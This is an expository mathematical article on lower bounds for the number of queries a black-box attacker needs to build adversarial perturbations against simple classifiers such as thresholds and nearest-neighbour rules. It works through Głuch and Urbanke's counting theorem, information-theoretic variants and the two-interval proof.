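# Provable limits on query-bounded attacks against simple classifiers

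## The attacker, the classifier and what is counted

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained classifier mislabels it. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, reprints a well-known case from 2013 in which a neural network labelled a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich after a small change to the image. Because the attacker acts after training has ended, researchers call this an evasion attack, as opposed to a poisoning attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

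The difficulty of such an attack depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the full description of the classifier, which for a neural network means its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat the two as ends of one scale, set by the number of queries the attacker may make. An attacker with no queries knows only the task and the learning method, and it comes to know the classifier exactly as the number of queries grows without limit.

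For some classifiers, an attacker needs few queries to gain white-box knowledge. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, give the example of a monotone conjunction, a rule over n yes/no features that answers "yes" exactly when every feature on some hidden list is present. The attacker sends the n inputs that each lack a single feature. Each "no" shows that the missing feature is on the list, so after n queries the attacker knows the whole classifier. Głuch and Urbanke ask how many queries an attacker needs to do nearly as well as one who knows the whole classifier, which may take fewer queries than recovering it.

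### Risk, error set and adversarial risk

A classification task consists of a distribution over inputs X and a true labelling h, which gives every possible input the label −1 or +1. A learning algorithm takes a training set S of m random labelled inputs and returns a classifier f.

A threshold on a line illustrates the definitions. Let inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the true label be +1 from 0.5 upwards and −1 below. The learner receives 100 labelled inputs and places its threshold T halfway between the largest input labelled −1 and the smallest labelled +1. On average, T differs from 0.5 by about 0.005, and it is equally likely to fall above or below. Suppose the training set gives T = 0.505.

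The risk δ is the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input, and the error set is the set of all points where classifier and truth disagree:

R(f) = P[ f(X) ≠ h(X) ]

E(f) = { x : f(x) ≠ h(x) }

In the example, the error set is the interval from 0.5 to 0.505, and the risk is 0.005. In general, the error set also contains points that the distribution never produces. Those points add nothing to the risk, but an attacker can move inputs onto them.

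The adversarial risk η is the probability that some move of length at most ε makes the classifier give a label other than the input's true one:

AR(f, ε) = P[ there is a γ with ‖γ‖ ≤ ε and f(X + γ) ≠ h(X) ]

With ε = 0.05 and T = 0.505, an attacker can push any input between 0.5 and 0.555 below the threshold and any input between 0.455 and 0.5 above it. The adversarial risk is 0.1, twenty times the ordinary risk.

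A perturbation map p is a rule that assigns to every input x a new point p(x) at distance at most ε. Its success is

AR(f, p) = P[ f(p(X)) ≠ h(X) ]

An attacker who knows f can pick a harmful move for each input that has one and combine these moves into a single map. This map achieves AR(f, ε), so AR(f, ε) is the white-box optimum. Constructing this map needs some care on continuous spaces. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives conditions under which definitions of adversarial risk by enlarged sets, by maps and by randomised moves agree.

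### Which label the answer is compared with

The formula for adversarial risk compares f at the moved point with h at the original point. Głuch and Urbanke's proofs instead count how much probability a map carries into the error set, where f and h disagree at the same, moved point. These are different conditions, and the literature contains others. Diochnos and colleagues sorted them by what the classifier's answer at the moved point x′ has to differ from. On the threshold, with ε = 0.05, they give these values:

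| A move from x to x′ succeeds if | Adversarial risk at T = 0.505 | Adversarial risk at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x′) ≠ f(x), "prediction change" | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| f(x′) ≠ h(x), "corrupted instance" | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| f(x′) ≠ h(x′), "error region" | 0.105 | 0 |
| f(x′) differs from both h(x) and h(x′) | 0.055 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows why the choice of condition is disputed. At T = 0.5 the classifier makes no mistakes, yet the first two conditions give it an adversarial risk of 0.1, because the attacker can move inputs near 0.5 across the true boundary and the classifier correctly changes its answer. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) avoids this by not counting moves that change the reference label, which is the idea behind the last row. Gourdeau gives a starker example with a conjunction of three features, uniform random inputs and an attacker who may flip one feature. Under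 the corrupted-instance condition, the perfectly correct classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/2, while a classifier that always answers "no" has 1/8.

Still, the corrupted-instance condition is the common one, and recent theory continues to use it. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), for example, penalises any point that an attacker can push into the opposite class. The condition's practical advantage is that one can evaluate it on a labelled sample without knowing the true label of any other point. The error-region condition depends on the true label of the moved point, so one cannot write it as an ordinary loss on labelled examples, as Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) point out in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*.

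The two conditions coincide when the true label is constant within distance ε of every input from the distribution. Then h(x′) = h(x) for every permitted move, and the adversarial risk is the probability that an input lies within ε of the error set. In general, the two risks differ by at most the probability that an input has a true boundary within ε. In the threshold example that probability is 0.1, and the risks differ by exactly this amount at T = 0.5.

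Whether real data meet the condition is partly a matter of judgement. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) assumes it holds for images and voice. Gourdeau says only that it generally holds for CIFAR-10 photographs, where boats and dogs are far apart, but not always for MNIST's handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn a three into an eight. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends the corrupted-instance condition when a wide margin separates the classes and the error-region condition when much of the data lies near the boundary.

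Głuch and Urbanke's tasks have a margin. In one, the data lie on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 with the true boundary at 1.15, so moving a data point by 0.1 never takes it across the boundary. In the other, the data lie on two parallel intervals and ε is a tenth of the distance between them, so a move of length ε doesn't cross the boundary either, provided each point of the plane has the label of the nearer interval. Switching between the two conditions is therefore harmless for these tasks. In general, though, their lower bound needs either a margin or a definition of success by the error set, as the query counts for the threshold show.

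### Counting queries

A query-bounded adversary is a procedure that puts at most q questions of the form "is f(x) = +1?" to the classifier and then outputs a perturbation map. Each question may depend on the earlier answers. Głuch and Urbanke set no limit on its computation, and they let it know the data distribution, the true labelling and the learning algorithm. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some such adversary A satisfies

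P[ AR(f, A(f)) ≥ α · AR(f, ε) ] ≥ 1 − κ

where the outer probability runs over random training sets S, and over the learner's own random choices if it makes any. The approximation constant α is the share of the white-box optimum that counts as success, and the error probability κ is the share of training sets on which the adversary may fail. The standard values are α = 1/2 and κ = 0.01. In words, the attacker must find at least half of what full knowledge would give, for 99 training sets in 100.

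Both constants matter more than they seem to. In the threshold example, with success counted by the error set, an attacker who has made no queries does not know whether the error set lies just above or just below 0.5. Inputs between 0.45 and 0.55 can reach either side, but the map must send each of them to only one. The attacker can send the lower half of these inputs up to 0.5 and the upper half down to just below 0.5, and shift all other inputs by 0.05 towards the middle. If T misses by 0.005 in either direction, this map moves about 0.055 of the probability into the error set, compared with a white-box optimum of 0.105. That is 52 per cent of the optimum, so the query complexity at α = 1/2 is zero.

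When α rises to 0.9, no single map does that well on both sides, so the attacker needs at least one query. One is enough, because the answer at 0.5 reveals the side, and sending everything there achieves practically all of the optimum. The query complexity is therefore 1. If κ also rises to 1/2, the query complexity drops back to zero, because an attacker who guesses the side is right for half of all training sets.

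Under the corrupted-instance condition, the attacker needs no queries at any α, because pushing each input by ε towards the other class is the best move wherever T lies. The threshold has no margin, and in this case the choice of condition alone determines whether an attacker aiming at 90 per cent needs a query.

A lower bound on query complexity is therefore stronger when α is small and κ is large. At κ = 0.01, a lower bound of a thousand queries rules out only attackers who use fewer queries and succeed on at least 99 per cent of training sets. An attacker could still succeed on 98 per cent with ten queries. A query complexity of zero can mean either that the error set is easy to predict or that the white-box optimum is zero, in which case any map meets the target.

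### Why the training set has to stay secret

The attacker in this model lacks only the training set S and any random bits the learner used. If the learner is deterministic, an attacker who obtains S doesn't need queries. The attacker can run the learning algorithm on S to get the same classifier f, check for every x whether a harmful move exists, and construct the optimal map. For the threshold classifier, this only requires averaging the two training inputs closest to 0.5 on either side.

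The training set acts as a secret key, and a query bound measures how slowly the classifier's answers reveal the part of the key that an attacker needs. If the learner is deterministic and its training set is public, the bound offers no protection, however large it is. A randomised learner trained on public data still keeps some secrecy, as long as its random bits stay hidden and substantially affect where the classifier makes errors.

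Diochnos and colleagues note that security against attackers with unlimited computation is the stronger kind, because it covers every efficient attacker as well. But a bound proved under this assumption may be far below the number of queries a real attacker would need.

### One map or one input at a time

Głuch and Urbanke require the attacker to produce a perturbation map for the whole distribution, fixed once querying has ended. They took this requirement from practice. In an attack that Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker labels a dataset by querying the target, trains a substitute network on it, and crafts inputs against the substitute. The attack relies on transfer, meaning that an input crafted to fool one model often fools another trained for the same task. The attacker crafts these inputs without querying the target again, and so has in effect built a perturbation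 map.

In many other attacks, the attacker has one particular input and uses queries on that input alone. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) studies this setting, with an attacker that sees only the top label and looks for a small change that alters it. On the threshold, such an attacker needs a single query. For an input x above 0.5, it asks for the label at x − 0.05. Ashtiani and colleagues count queries this way, letting the number of queries grow with the number of inputs under attack. They require the attacker to find an adversarial example wherever one exists.

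Lower bounds are easier to prove for maps. Once the map is fixed, we only need to determine how many training sets it would succeed against, and the details of the querying no longer matter. An attacker who queries near each target leaves no fixed object to analyse. However, a large bound for maps does not rule out an attack on one chosen input with few queries.

### A relative target

Success could also be defined as reaching a fixed adversarial risk, say 0.2, instead of a share of the white-box optimum. A lower bound on queries would then require only an upper bound on the risk each map can achieve. A relative target also requires a second estimate, to show that an attacker with full knowledge would achieve a clearly higher risk. But the relative target separates the attacker's ignorance from the classifier's robustness. If the target were fixed at 0.2 and the classifier's white-box optimum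 were 0.1, no number of queries would be enough, and the query count would not measure the effect of secrecy.

A relative bound does not guarantee that the damage is low. If the best white-box attack fools the classifier on 80 per cent of inputs, an attacker who achieves less than half that rate may still fool it on 39 per cent.

### Yes/no answers or scores

Many deployed classifiers return a confidence score along with the label, and the score can reveal far more than the label does. If the threshold classifier returned x − T, one query would reveal T exactly. With only yes/no answers, an attacker has to locate T by repeated halving, which takes about ten queries for an accuracy of one thousandth. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, proves more generally that the number of queries an attacker needs scales inversely with the information each answer leaks.

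An attacker who receives only q yes/no answers can see at most 2^q different sequences of replies, and so can end with at most 2^q different maps. The general lower bound starts from this count. This argument does not carry over unchanged to a classifier that returns its scores.

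## How a query lower bound is proved

Głuch and Urbanke derive most of their query lower bounds from one general result, Theorem 1. It reduces the problem to how often a single perturbation map, chosen in advance, would succeed against a classifier trained on random data.

Write f_S for the classifier that the learner returns on training set S. A map p succeeds on S if

(probability that p(X) lands in the error set of f_S) ≥ α · AR(f_S, ε)

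Let P be the largest share of training sets, measured by their probability, on which any one map succeeds. Theorem 1 is then

query complexity ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / P )

The quantity log₂(1/P) is the entropy of the error set in bits. At κ = 0.01, the bound is this entropy minus 0.0145, rounded up to a whole number of queries. Each halving of P adds one query to the bound. Głuch and Urbanke state the theorem for α = 1/2 and remark that it holds for every α. P depends on α because a given map succeeds on fewer training sets when the target is more demanding.

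To check the bound on the threshold classifier, suppose the threshold is 0.495 or 0.505 with equal probability. At α = 0.9, a map can succeed for only one of these thresholds, so P = 1/2 and the bound is log₂(1.98), which rounds up to one query. If κ rises to 1/2, the bound falls to log₂(1) = 0. At α = 1/2, the hedging map succeeds for both thresholds, so P = 1 and the bound is again zero. All three values match the true query complexities.

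### The attacker as a tree

A deterministic attacker that asks at most q yes/no questions makes the same first query for every classifier, because it has learned nothing yet. Its second query can depend only on the first answer, so there are at most two possible second queries, then at most four possible third queries, and so on. The strategy is therefore a binary tree. Each inner node holds a query point, each branch corresponds to an answer, and each leaf holds the perturbation map that the attacker outputs there.

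A tree of depth q has at most 2^q leaves. Unlimited computing power helps the attacker choose good query points and good maps but cannot add leaves. With ten queries, the attacker chooses from at most 1,024 maps, all of which it could have written down before the first query.

Once the attacker has fixed its tree, the training set alone determines which leaf it reaches. The tree therefore sorts all training sets into at most 2^q groups. Consider the group that arrives at a leaf with map p. The attacker succeeds on those members of the group on which p succeeds. Since p succeeds on at most a share P of all training sets, this leaf contributes at most P to the attacker's success. Adding up the leaves gives

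1 − κ ≤ (share of training sets on which the attacker succeeds) ≤ 2^q · P

and taking logarithms gives the theorem. If the learner also uses random bits, the tree sorts pairs of a training set and a bit sequence, and the rest of the argument stays the same. Nor do the training data have to be a fixed number of independent draws. Głuch and Urbanke rely on this freedom for the nearest-neighbour learner, where they let the number of training points vary at random.

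*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same count in statistics. It considers an analyst who repeatedly consults a holdout set, which is data kept aside for checking conclusions, and may end up overfitting to it. Suppose that each fixed conclusion would mislead on at most a share β of possible holdout sets. If the earlier steps of the analysis can have at most K different outcomes, the final conclusion misleads with probability at most K · β. The holdout set corresponds to the secret training set, and a misleading conclusion to a successful attack.

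### The entropy version of the proof

Głuch and Urbanke's own proof of the same inequality is longer. They consider only the training sets on which the attacker succeeds and let W be the leaf the attacker reaches. Each leaf accounts for at most a fraction P of all training sets, and the successful ones make up at least 1 − κ, so no value of W has a probability above P/(1 − κ). The attacker's queries are yes/no questions that identify W. Identifying W this way takes, on average, at least as many questions as its Shannon entropy, the standard measure of average uncertainty in bits.

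Shannon entropy is never smaller than min-entropy, which is the logarithm of one over the largest single probability. The min-entropy of W is at least log₂((1 − κ)/P), so the average number of queries is too. The maximum q cannot be below the average, so this gives the same bound on q as counting leaves. The entropy version also bounds the average itself, so an attacker who stops early on some training sets still needs at least log₂((1 − κ)/P) queries on average over the training sets where it succeeds.

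*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes a more general form of min-entropy, used in research on information leaks. This form depends on a gain function, which assigns a value to each pair of guess and secret. If the secret is the training set, the guess is a map, and the gain is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this entropy is log₂(1/P).

The theorem would fail if it were stated with Shannon entropy. Suppose that half of all training sets lead to the same error set, while the other half are spread evenly over 2^1000 other error sets, and no single map works for any two of those. The Shannon entropy of the error set is then 501 bits. But an attacker who always uses the map for the common error set succeeds on half of the training sets without making a query, so the query complexity at κ = 1/2 is zero.

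At κ = 0.01, the theorem gives a weak bound for the same example. P is 1/2, so the bound is only one query, although an attacker who fails on at most 1 per cent of all training sets can fail on at most 2 per cent of the spread-out half. Applying the theorem to that half alone, where P is 2^−1000, raises the bound to 1,000 queries. Głuch and Urbanke restrict the training sets in this way when they relate query complexity to accuracy.

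### An error in one of 1,024 places

For a fuller example, suppose that all inputs of class −1 lie in a tight cluster, far from the inputs of class +1. A ring of 1,024 places surrounds the cluster, and an attacker can move any input in the cluster to any of them. The true label of every place on the ring is −1. The learner classifies all the data correctly but wrongly assigns +1 to one place on the ring. The training set determines which place, and all 1,024 are equally likely.

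An attacker who knows the place sends the entire cluster there, but a map chosen in advance has to divide the cluster among the places. At α = 0.9, such a map can put 90 per cent of the cluster in at most one of the 1,024 places, so P = 1/1,024. The bound is log₂(0.99 × 1,024) = 9.99, so the attacker needs at least ten queries.

Whether ten queries are enough depends on the classifier's answers elsewhere. Suppose there is a second ring further out, which no input can reach. If the error is at place i, the classifier answers +1 at places 1 to i of the outer ring and −1 at all later ones. These extra mistakes are harmless in themselves, but they let the attacker use binary search. The attacker first queries place 513 of the outer ring. If the answer is −1, the error lies in places 1 to 512, and otherwise in places 513 to 1,024. Each further query halves the remaining candidates, so the attacker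 finds the error in ten queries on every training set, which meets the bound.

At the standard α = 1/2, a map can send half of the cluster to one place and half to another, so it succeeds for both. This doubles P to 1/512 and lowers the bound to nine queries. An attack can match this bound by halving the set of possible places nine times, then sending half of the cluster to each of the two that remain.

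The error probability has little effect on this bound. At α = 0.9, an attacker that must succeed on only half of the training sets needs nine queries instead of ten, and one that must succeed on only 1% of them still needs four.

### Richer answers

If a classifier's answer can take L different values, each node of the tree has up to L branches, and q queries lead to at most L^q leaves. P does not change, because its definition involves no queries. The same addition over leaves gives

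q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / P ) / log₂ L

If the bound for yes/no answers is exactly 1,000 queries, the bound for a classifier that returns one of ten labels is 302. For a classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1 with three decimals, which has 1,001 possible values, the bound is 101. For scores of unlimited precision, L is infinite and the argument correctly gives no useful bound, because one exact score can reveal a threshold completely.

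### Attackers who toss coins

Głuch and Urbanke define the attacker as deterministic and say they believe randomness would not fundamentally change their results. For Theorem 1 this is easy to prove. Suppose an attacker tosses coins to choose its queries and its map, and succeeds with probability at least 1 − κ over both the training set and the coins. This probability is an average over all sequences of tosses, so at least one sequence does at least as well as the average. An attacker that always uses that sequence is deterministic, makes no more queries, and succeeds on at least a share 1 − κ of training sets, so the bound applies to it.

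The argument works because the coins are independent of the training set. Głuch and Urbanke use the same step to build an attack on errors shaped like spherical caps. They show that randomly chosen query points work with high probability, so some fixed set of query points also works.

The argument changes if an attacker tosses a new coin for every input it moves and its success is averaged over those coins. Such a random map can send half of a set of identical inputs to one place and half to another, which no deterministic map can do. The count of leaves still holds, but P has to be the largest success of any random map.

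### What an answer is worth

In the count of leaves, each answer doubles the number of maps the attacker can choose from only if both answers are possible at every node. The bound is close to the truth only if the answers also split the remaining training sets roughly in half. Queries to an accurate classifier usually meet neither condition, because the attacker knows the true label of each point it queries and the classifier nearly always returns that label.

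Removing the outer ring from the example shows how much this can weaken the bound. The attacker can now only test places on the inner ring one at a time, and each query has a one in 1,024 chance of finding the error. After q queries that miss the error, it can still guess one untested place, so it succeeds on (q + 1)/1,024 of the training sets. To reach 99 per cent at α = 0.9, it needs 1,013 queries. P is the same as before, so Theorem 1 still gives a lower bound of ten. The attacker can reach only q + 1 of the tree's 2^q leaves, one for each query that could find the error and one for missing every time.

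A different argument recovers the true number. At every point x, one answer is at least as common as the other over random training sets. Let β be the largest probability of the rarer answer at any point the attacker may query. Follow the path through the tree along which every answer is the common one. This path contains at most q fixed query points and ends in one fixed map. The classifier gives a rare answer somewhere on the path with probability at most q · β. If it gives none, the attacker outputs that one map, which succeeds on at most a share P of training sets. Hence

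1 − κ ≤ P + q · β, so q ≥ (1 − κ − P) / β

With β = P = 1/1,024, this bound is 1,013 queries, exactly the number the attacker needs. It grows in proportion to 1/β, whereas the bound in Theorem 1 grows only with the logarithm of 1/P.

However, β has to be small at every point the attacker may query, including points far from any data. A low risk does not guarantee this, because mistakes at such points do not count towards the risk. With the outer ring in place, for example, the classifier still labels every data point correctly, but near the middle of the ring both answers are about equally common. Then β is about 1/2, and the argument gives a lower bound of only two queries, which is weaker than the bound in Theorem 1.

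In the SparseValidate method of Dwork and colleagues, an analyst asks yes/no questions about the holdout set, and most of the answers match what the analyst expected. A record of the exchange only has to list the exceptions, so it needs few bits. With 1,000 questions and at most one exception, there are 1,001 possible records instead of 2^1000. The analyst can therefore ask many more questions before the holdout set becomes unreliable.

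One can also charge the attacker for the information it actually gains. This is the approach of Fano's inequality, a standard tool for proving that a hidden quantity is hard to guess. If I is the average information in bits that the attacker's answers carry about the training set, a general form of the inequality gives

I ≥ (1 − κ) · log₂(1/P) − 1

*Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds on Bayes Risk in Decentralized Estimation* (2016) contains a version of the inequality for estimating a quantity to within a given distance, where P is the largest probability that any one fixed guess falls within that distance. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) proves the inequality for any success criterion with two outcomes. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) recovers a generalised form within a framework that also covers adaptive decisions.

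For the inner ring, the attacker must gain at least 8.9 bits. A question with a one in 1,024 chance of a surprising answer carries only 0.011 bits, so the attacker needs about 800 queries. This figure is far closer to 1,013 than the ten queries in Theorem 1 are. *Bits Leaked per Query* uses a bound of the same form for K equally likely secrets and divides it by its estimate of the leakage per answer for language models.

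Fano's inequality gives a weaker bound against attackers who rarely succeed. On the ring, it requires only four bits at κ = 1/2 and none at κ = 0.9, whereas counting the leaves gives bounds of nine and seven queries. This is because I is an average. Dwork and colleagues note that an average gain of k bits can leave the probability of a bad event as high as k/(2 · log₂(1/P)), where P is its probability without the gain. If P is 2^−100, an average gain of ten bits may allow success in 5 per cent of cases, because the attacker might learn a great deal on a few occasions and nothing otherwise. By contrast, ten yes/no answers can raise the probability of success to at most 2^−90. Głuch and Urbanke's count therefore suits guarantees that must hold even against attackers who accept a small chance of success.

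### Why P is hard to bound

Once P is known, the theorem follows in one line of arithmetic. Most of the work in Głuch and Urbanke's proofs is showing that P is small enough for the bound to be useful. A guarantee of 1,000 queries requires a P of about 10^−301 for every map that stays within distance ε, including maps designed with full knowledge of the task and the learner.

Uncertainty about the error's position protects the classifier only if the same inputs would have to move differently for different training sets. Suppose instead that the 1,024 places where the error could be lie far apart, each with its own small cluster of inputs beside it. The error is as hard to locate as before, but a single map that sends every input to the place next to it reaches the white-box optimum wherever the error lies. P is then 1, and the attacker needs no queries.

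Setting the target relative to the white-box optimum adds a second difficulty, because that optimum also varies with the training set. A proof must show that, for nearly all training sets, the probability mass a map moves into the error set stays below α times the optimum for that training set.

If a learner can return at most M different classifiers, Theorem 1 can never give a lower bound above log₂ M queries, however well P is estimated. At least one of those classifiers occurs with probability 1/M or more, so the best map against it succeeds with at least that probability. For a classifier with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each, the limit is 32,000 queries.

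Głuch and Urbanke bound P in three ways, depending on the learner. For nearest neighbours on two parallel intervals, they use independence between distant regions. The errors in one stretch depend almost entirely on nearby training points, so a map would have to succeed by chance in many separate stretches, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of stretches.

For a simplified model of quadratic networks on concentric spheres, the proof uses rotational symmetry. The error is equally likely to face in any direction, and in high dimension two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A map that does well against an error in one direction does worse against an error in a nearly perpendicular direction, so any one map can do well for only an exponentially small share of directions.

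The proof relating query complexity to accuracy starts with the probability that a fixed map carries a point into the error set, averaged over random training sets. Markov's inequality then limits how often this probability can be large, because a nonnegative quantity exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t. This argument doesn't require independence or symmetry. It assumes only that the classifier rarely errs at any given point within ε of the data. However, it gives a much larger P, which shrinks only in proportion to the error rate.

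## Nearest neighbour on two parallel intervals

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule gives every point the label of the closest training input, so each training input affects labels only nearby. An attacker who has worked out the decision boundary in one place has learned almost nothing about it further along. Głuch and Urbanke therefore expect attacks on the rule to need many queries.

The proof covers one task in the plane. The data lie on two parallel line segments of length m, a distance z apart. Inputs on the lower segment have the label −1 and inputs on the upper one +1. The learner stores 2m random inputs, about one per unit of length on each segment, so z is the distance between the classes in average sample spacings. The attacker may move an input by ε = z/10.

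### Where the errors lie

Put the lower line at height 0 and the upper one at height z, and take a stored input on the upper line at horizontal position a. A point (x, y) is closer to the lower line than to this input if y² < (x − a)² + (y − z)², which simplifies to

y < z/2 + (x − a)² / (2z)

The boundary is a parabola whose lowest point is halfway between the lines, directly below the stored input. Suppose for now that samples fill the lower line so densely that every point has one directly below it. The classifier then answers −1 exactly at the points below every upper sample's parabola. The parabolas of two neighbouring upper samples cross at a peak between them, and the peak is higher when the gap is wider. The classifier is wrong at every point under the peak and above the halfway line.

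For an input on the upper line, y = z, so the rule errs only if the nearest upper sample is more than z away, which requires a gap longer than 2z between upper samples. If an attacker first pushes the input straight down by z/10, the condition becomes (x − a)² > 0.8z². The nearest upper sample then needs to be more than about 0.894z away horizontally, which requires a gap longer than 4√5z/5, or about 1.79z.

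With one randomly placed sample per unit of length, the probability that no sample lies within a distance d on either side of a given point is e^(−2d). The ordinary risk is therefore about e^(−2z), and the straight-down push succeeds on a fraction of about e^(−1.79z) of inputs. This push is a zero-query attack because it uses only the position of the two lines.

No map chosen in advance does better on average than a straight push. Away from the ends of the segments, the samples are equally likely to fall at any horizontal position, so the probability that a given point is misclassified depends only on its height. A straight push reaches the height where an error is most likely, and any sideways movement leaves the point short of it.

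### What the white-box attacker gains

An attacker who knows the samples can also aim sideways, towards the middle of a gap. The best direction is about 43 degrees from the vertical, which lets the attacker use inputs as close as 0.856z to the nearest sample. This works in gaps longer than about 1.85z. In gaps between 1.79z and 1.85z, the attacker aims at the peak.

Let z = 10, so the attacker can move an input by one unit. In a gap of length 20, the straight push succeeds on a stretch of 2.1 units, and the informed attack on 2.9. In a gap of length 18.2, which is barely long enough, the stretches are 0.3 and 1.0 units. Knowing the samples helps most, proportionally, in gaps that are barely long enough, which are also the most common of the long gaps.

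Głuch and Urbanke give formulas for the stretch an attacker can use in a gap of a given length. Averaging these over random gaps, with the lower line still treated as dense and the segments as very long, gives the following values.

| z | Ordinary risk | Zero-query attack | White-box optimum | Zero-query share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 × 10^−5 | 1.3 × 10^−4 | 1.8 × 10^−4 | 73% |
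| 10 | 2.1 × 10^−9 | 1.7 × 10^−8 | 2.9 × 10^−8 | 59% |
| 20 | 4.2 × 10^−18 | 2.9 × 10^−16 | 6.6 × 10^−16 | 44% |

The shares are approximate and probably somewhat too high, mostly at small z. The lower line has only one sample per unit, so the boundary has small bumps that an informed attacker can use but an attacker with a fixed map can't.

The zero-query share falls to one half at z ≈ 15. Below that distance, if the segments are long enough for these averages to hold, an attacker meets the standard target of α = 1/2 without making any queries. A query bound for these tasks can exist only for a more demanding target, which is the kind Głuch and Urbanke use.

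### The theorem and its proof

By their Theorem 2, for every z above some constant there is a number λ(z) between 0 and 1 such that an attacker needs at least c(z) · m queries to reach a share 1 − λ(z) of the white-box optimum on at least 90 per cent of training sets. The factor c(z) is positive and does not depend on m.

The proof first makes the number of samples random. Samples on each line follow a Poisson process, so the gaps between neighbours are independent and each exceeds length l with probability e^(−l). The total is then 2m only on average. Theorem 1 allows this, but returning to exactly 2m samples is also easy. The Poisson total equals 2m with probability about 1/√(4πm), and the samples are then distributed exactly as in the original task. Fixing the total at 2m can therefore raise P, the largest share of training sets on which one map succeeds, by a factor of at most √(4πm).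 For m = 1,000,000, this lowers the bound by about 12 queries.

The next step is to bound from above the success of a fixed map, which is a sum of contributions from the individual gaps. These contributions are not quite independent, because each gap starts where the previous one ends, and a map might happen to suit a gap that starts there. Głuch and Urbanke therefore assign the gaps to k groups in rotation, so that successive members of a group have k − 1 other gaps between them. The combined length of those gaps varies by about √k, which makes the position of the next member uncertain. Whatever the group's earlier gaps look like, the next one contributes at most (1 + z/√k) · e^(−1.79z) on average, hardly more than it would without that knowledge.

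A Chernoff-type argument then applies to each group: the exponential of the sum is averaged, the average is bounded factor by factor, and Markov's inequality gives the tail bound. The averages are finite because long gaps are exponentially rare. For any fixed percentage, the probability that a map beats e^(−1.79z) by that percentage falls exponentially with m.

The proof needs a lower bound on the white-box optimum, and for this bound it can't assume that the lower line is dense. Głuch and Urbanke shift the two parabolas of each gap inwards by a small distance ρ. A point under the shifted parabolas is an error whenever some lower sample lies nearly opposite, which happens with probability at least 1 − e^(−0.6√(ρz)). Different gaps contribute independently to this estimate, so the sum of their contributions stays close to its average. For large enough z, that average exceeds e^(−1.79z) by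 a factor of 1 + g(z), where g(z) > 0.

The two limits now combine. Except with probability exponentially small in m, a fixed map achieves less than (1 + g/2) · e^(−1.79z), while the optimum is more than (1 + 2g/3) · e^(−1.79z). The map's share of the optimum is then below

1 − λ(z) = (1 + g/2) / (1 + 2g/3)

(The printed proof mistakenly calls this ratio λ.) So P is at most a constant times e^(−cm), and since Theorem 1 uses the logarithm of P, it gives a query bound proportional to m. Letting the attacker fail on 90 per cent of training sets instead of 10 lowers the bound by only about three queries.

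### How far apart the lines must be

The ratio (1 + g/2)/(1 + 2g/3) is close to 1 when g is small and falls towards 3/4 as g grows, without reaching it. With the constants in the proof, the theorem therefore applies only to attackers who want more than three quarters of the optimum.

It also requires g to be positive, which fails at moderate distances. Shifting the parabolas loses much of the white-box optimum. Even with the best ρ, the estimate keeps only 37 per cent of it at z = 29. The optimum must then be at least 2.7 times the zero-query success for anything to remain, which happens only from about z = 29. At that distance the white-box optimum is about 8 × 10^−23, and the target share is 99.9 per cent. Other constants would lower the target share to one half, but only from about z = 60, where the optimum is around 10^−46.

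These limits probably come from the proof rather than the classifier. The informed attacker already has a clear advantage at z = 5, so analysing the lower line more carefully should extend the theorem to much smaller distances, though the target would still need to be above the zero-query share.

### What "linear in m" amounts to

A short calculation shows why the constant c(z) is extremely small. If neither line has a gap longer than 1.79z, no attacker can achieve anything, so the white-box optimum is zero and every map meets its target. Ignoring the ends of the segments, this happens with probability about exp(−2m · e^(−1.79z)). P is at least this large, so Theorem 1, applied to all training sets at once as in the proof, gives a bound of at most about 2.9 · m · e^(−1.79z) queries.

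A guarantee of 1,000 queries would need at least 2.7 million samples on each line at z = 5, 20 billion at z = 10, and about 10^25 at z = 29, where the proof begins to work. Leaving out the rare training sets without long gaps could raise the ceiling, perhaps tenfold at z = 5 and fiftyfold at z = 29, because an attacker also has to learn where each long gap is. The proof's constant is far below the ceiling. The proof uses k = 256z²/g² groups (about 140 million at z = 30) and applies the Chernoff argument to each group separately.

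A concrete attack gives an upper bound on the number of queries needed. At height 0.575z, every gap longer than 1.79z contains a stretch of errors more than z long, so an attacker who queries points z apart at that height finds an error in every such gap. At z = 10, about one query in 2,300 finds an error, and the attacker then locates both ends of that gap by binary search. The total for both lines is about 0.2m queries, a tenth of the number of training inputs. At z = 5, the total is about 0.6m.

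The true query complexity at z = 10 thus lies between a few hundred-millionths of m and a fifth of m. Locality suggests that it is near the upper end, provided m is large enough for many long gaps to exist. The answer to a useful query depends on the samples within a stretch a few times z long. In stretches the attacker hasn't queried, it can do no better on average than the straight push, which gives 59 per cent of the optimum. To reach 90 per cent overall, it has to query about three quarters of all stretches, and their number is proportional to m/z. This argument is only a sketch, since a full proof would have to handle queries far from both lines and gaps that straddle two stretches. But the argument avoids the exponentially small constant, which comes from counting how often one map succeeds.

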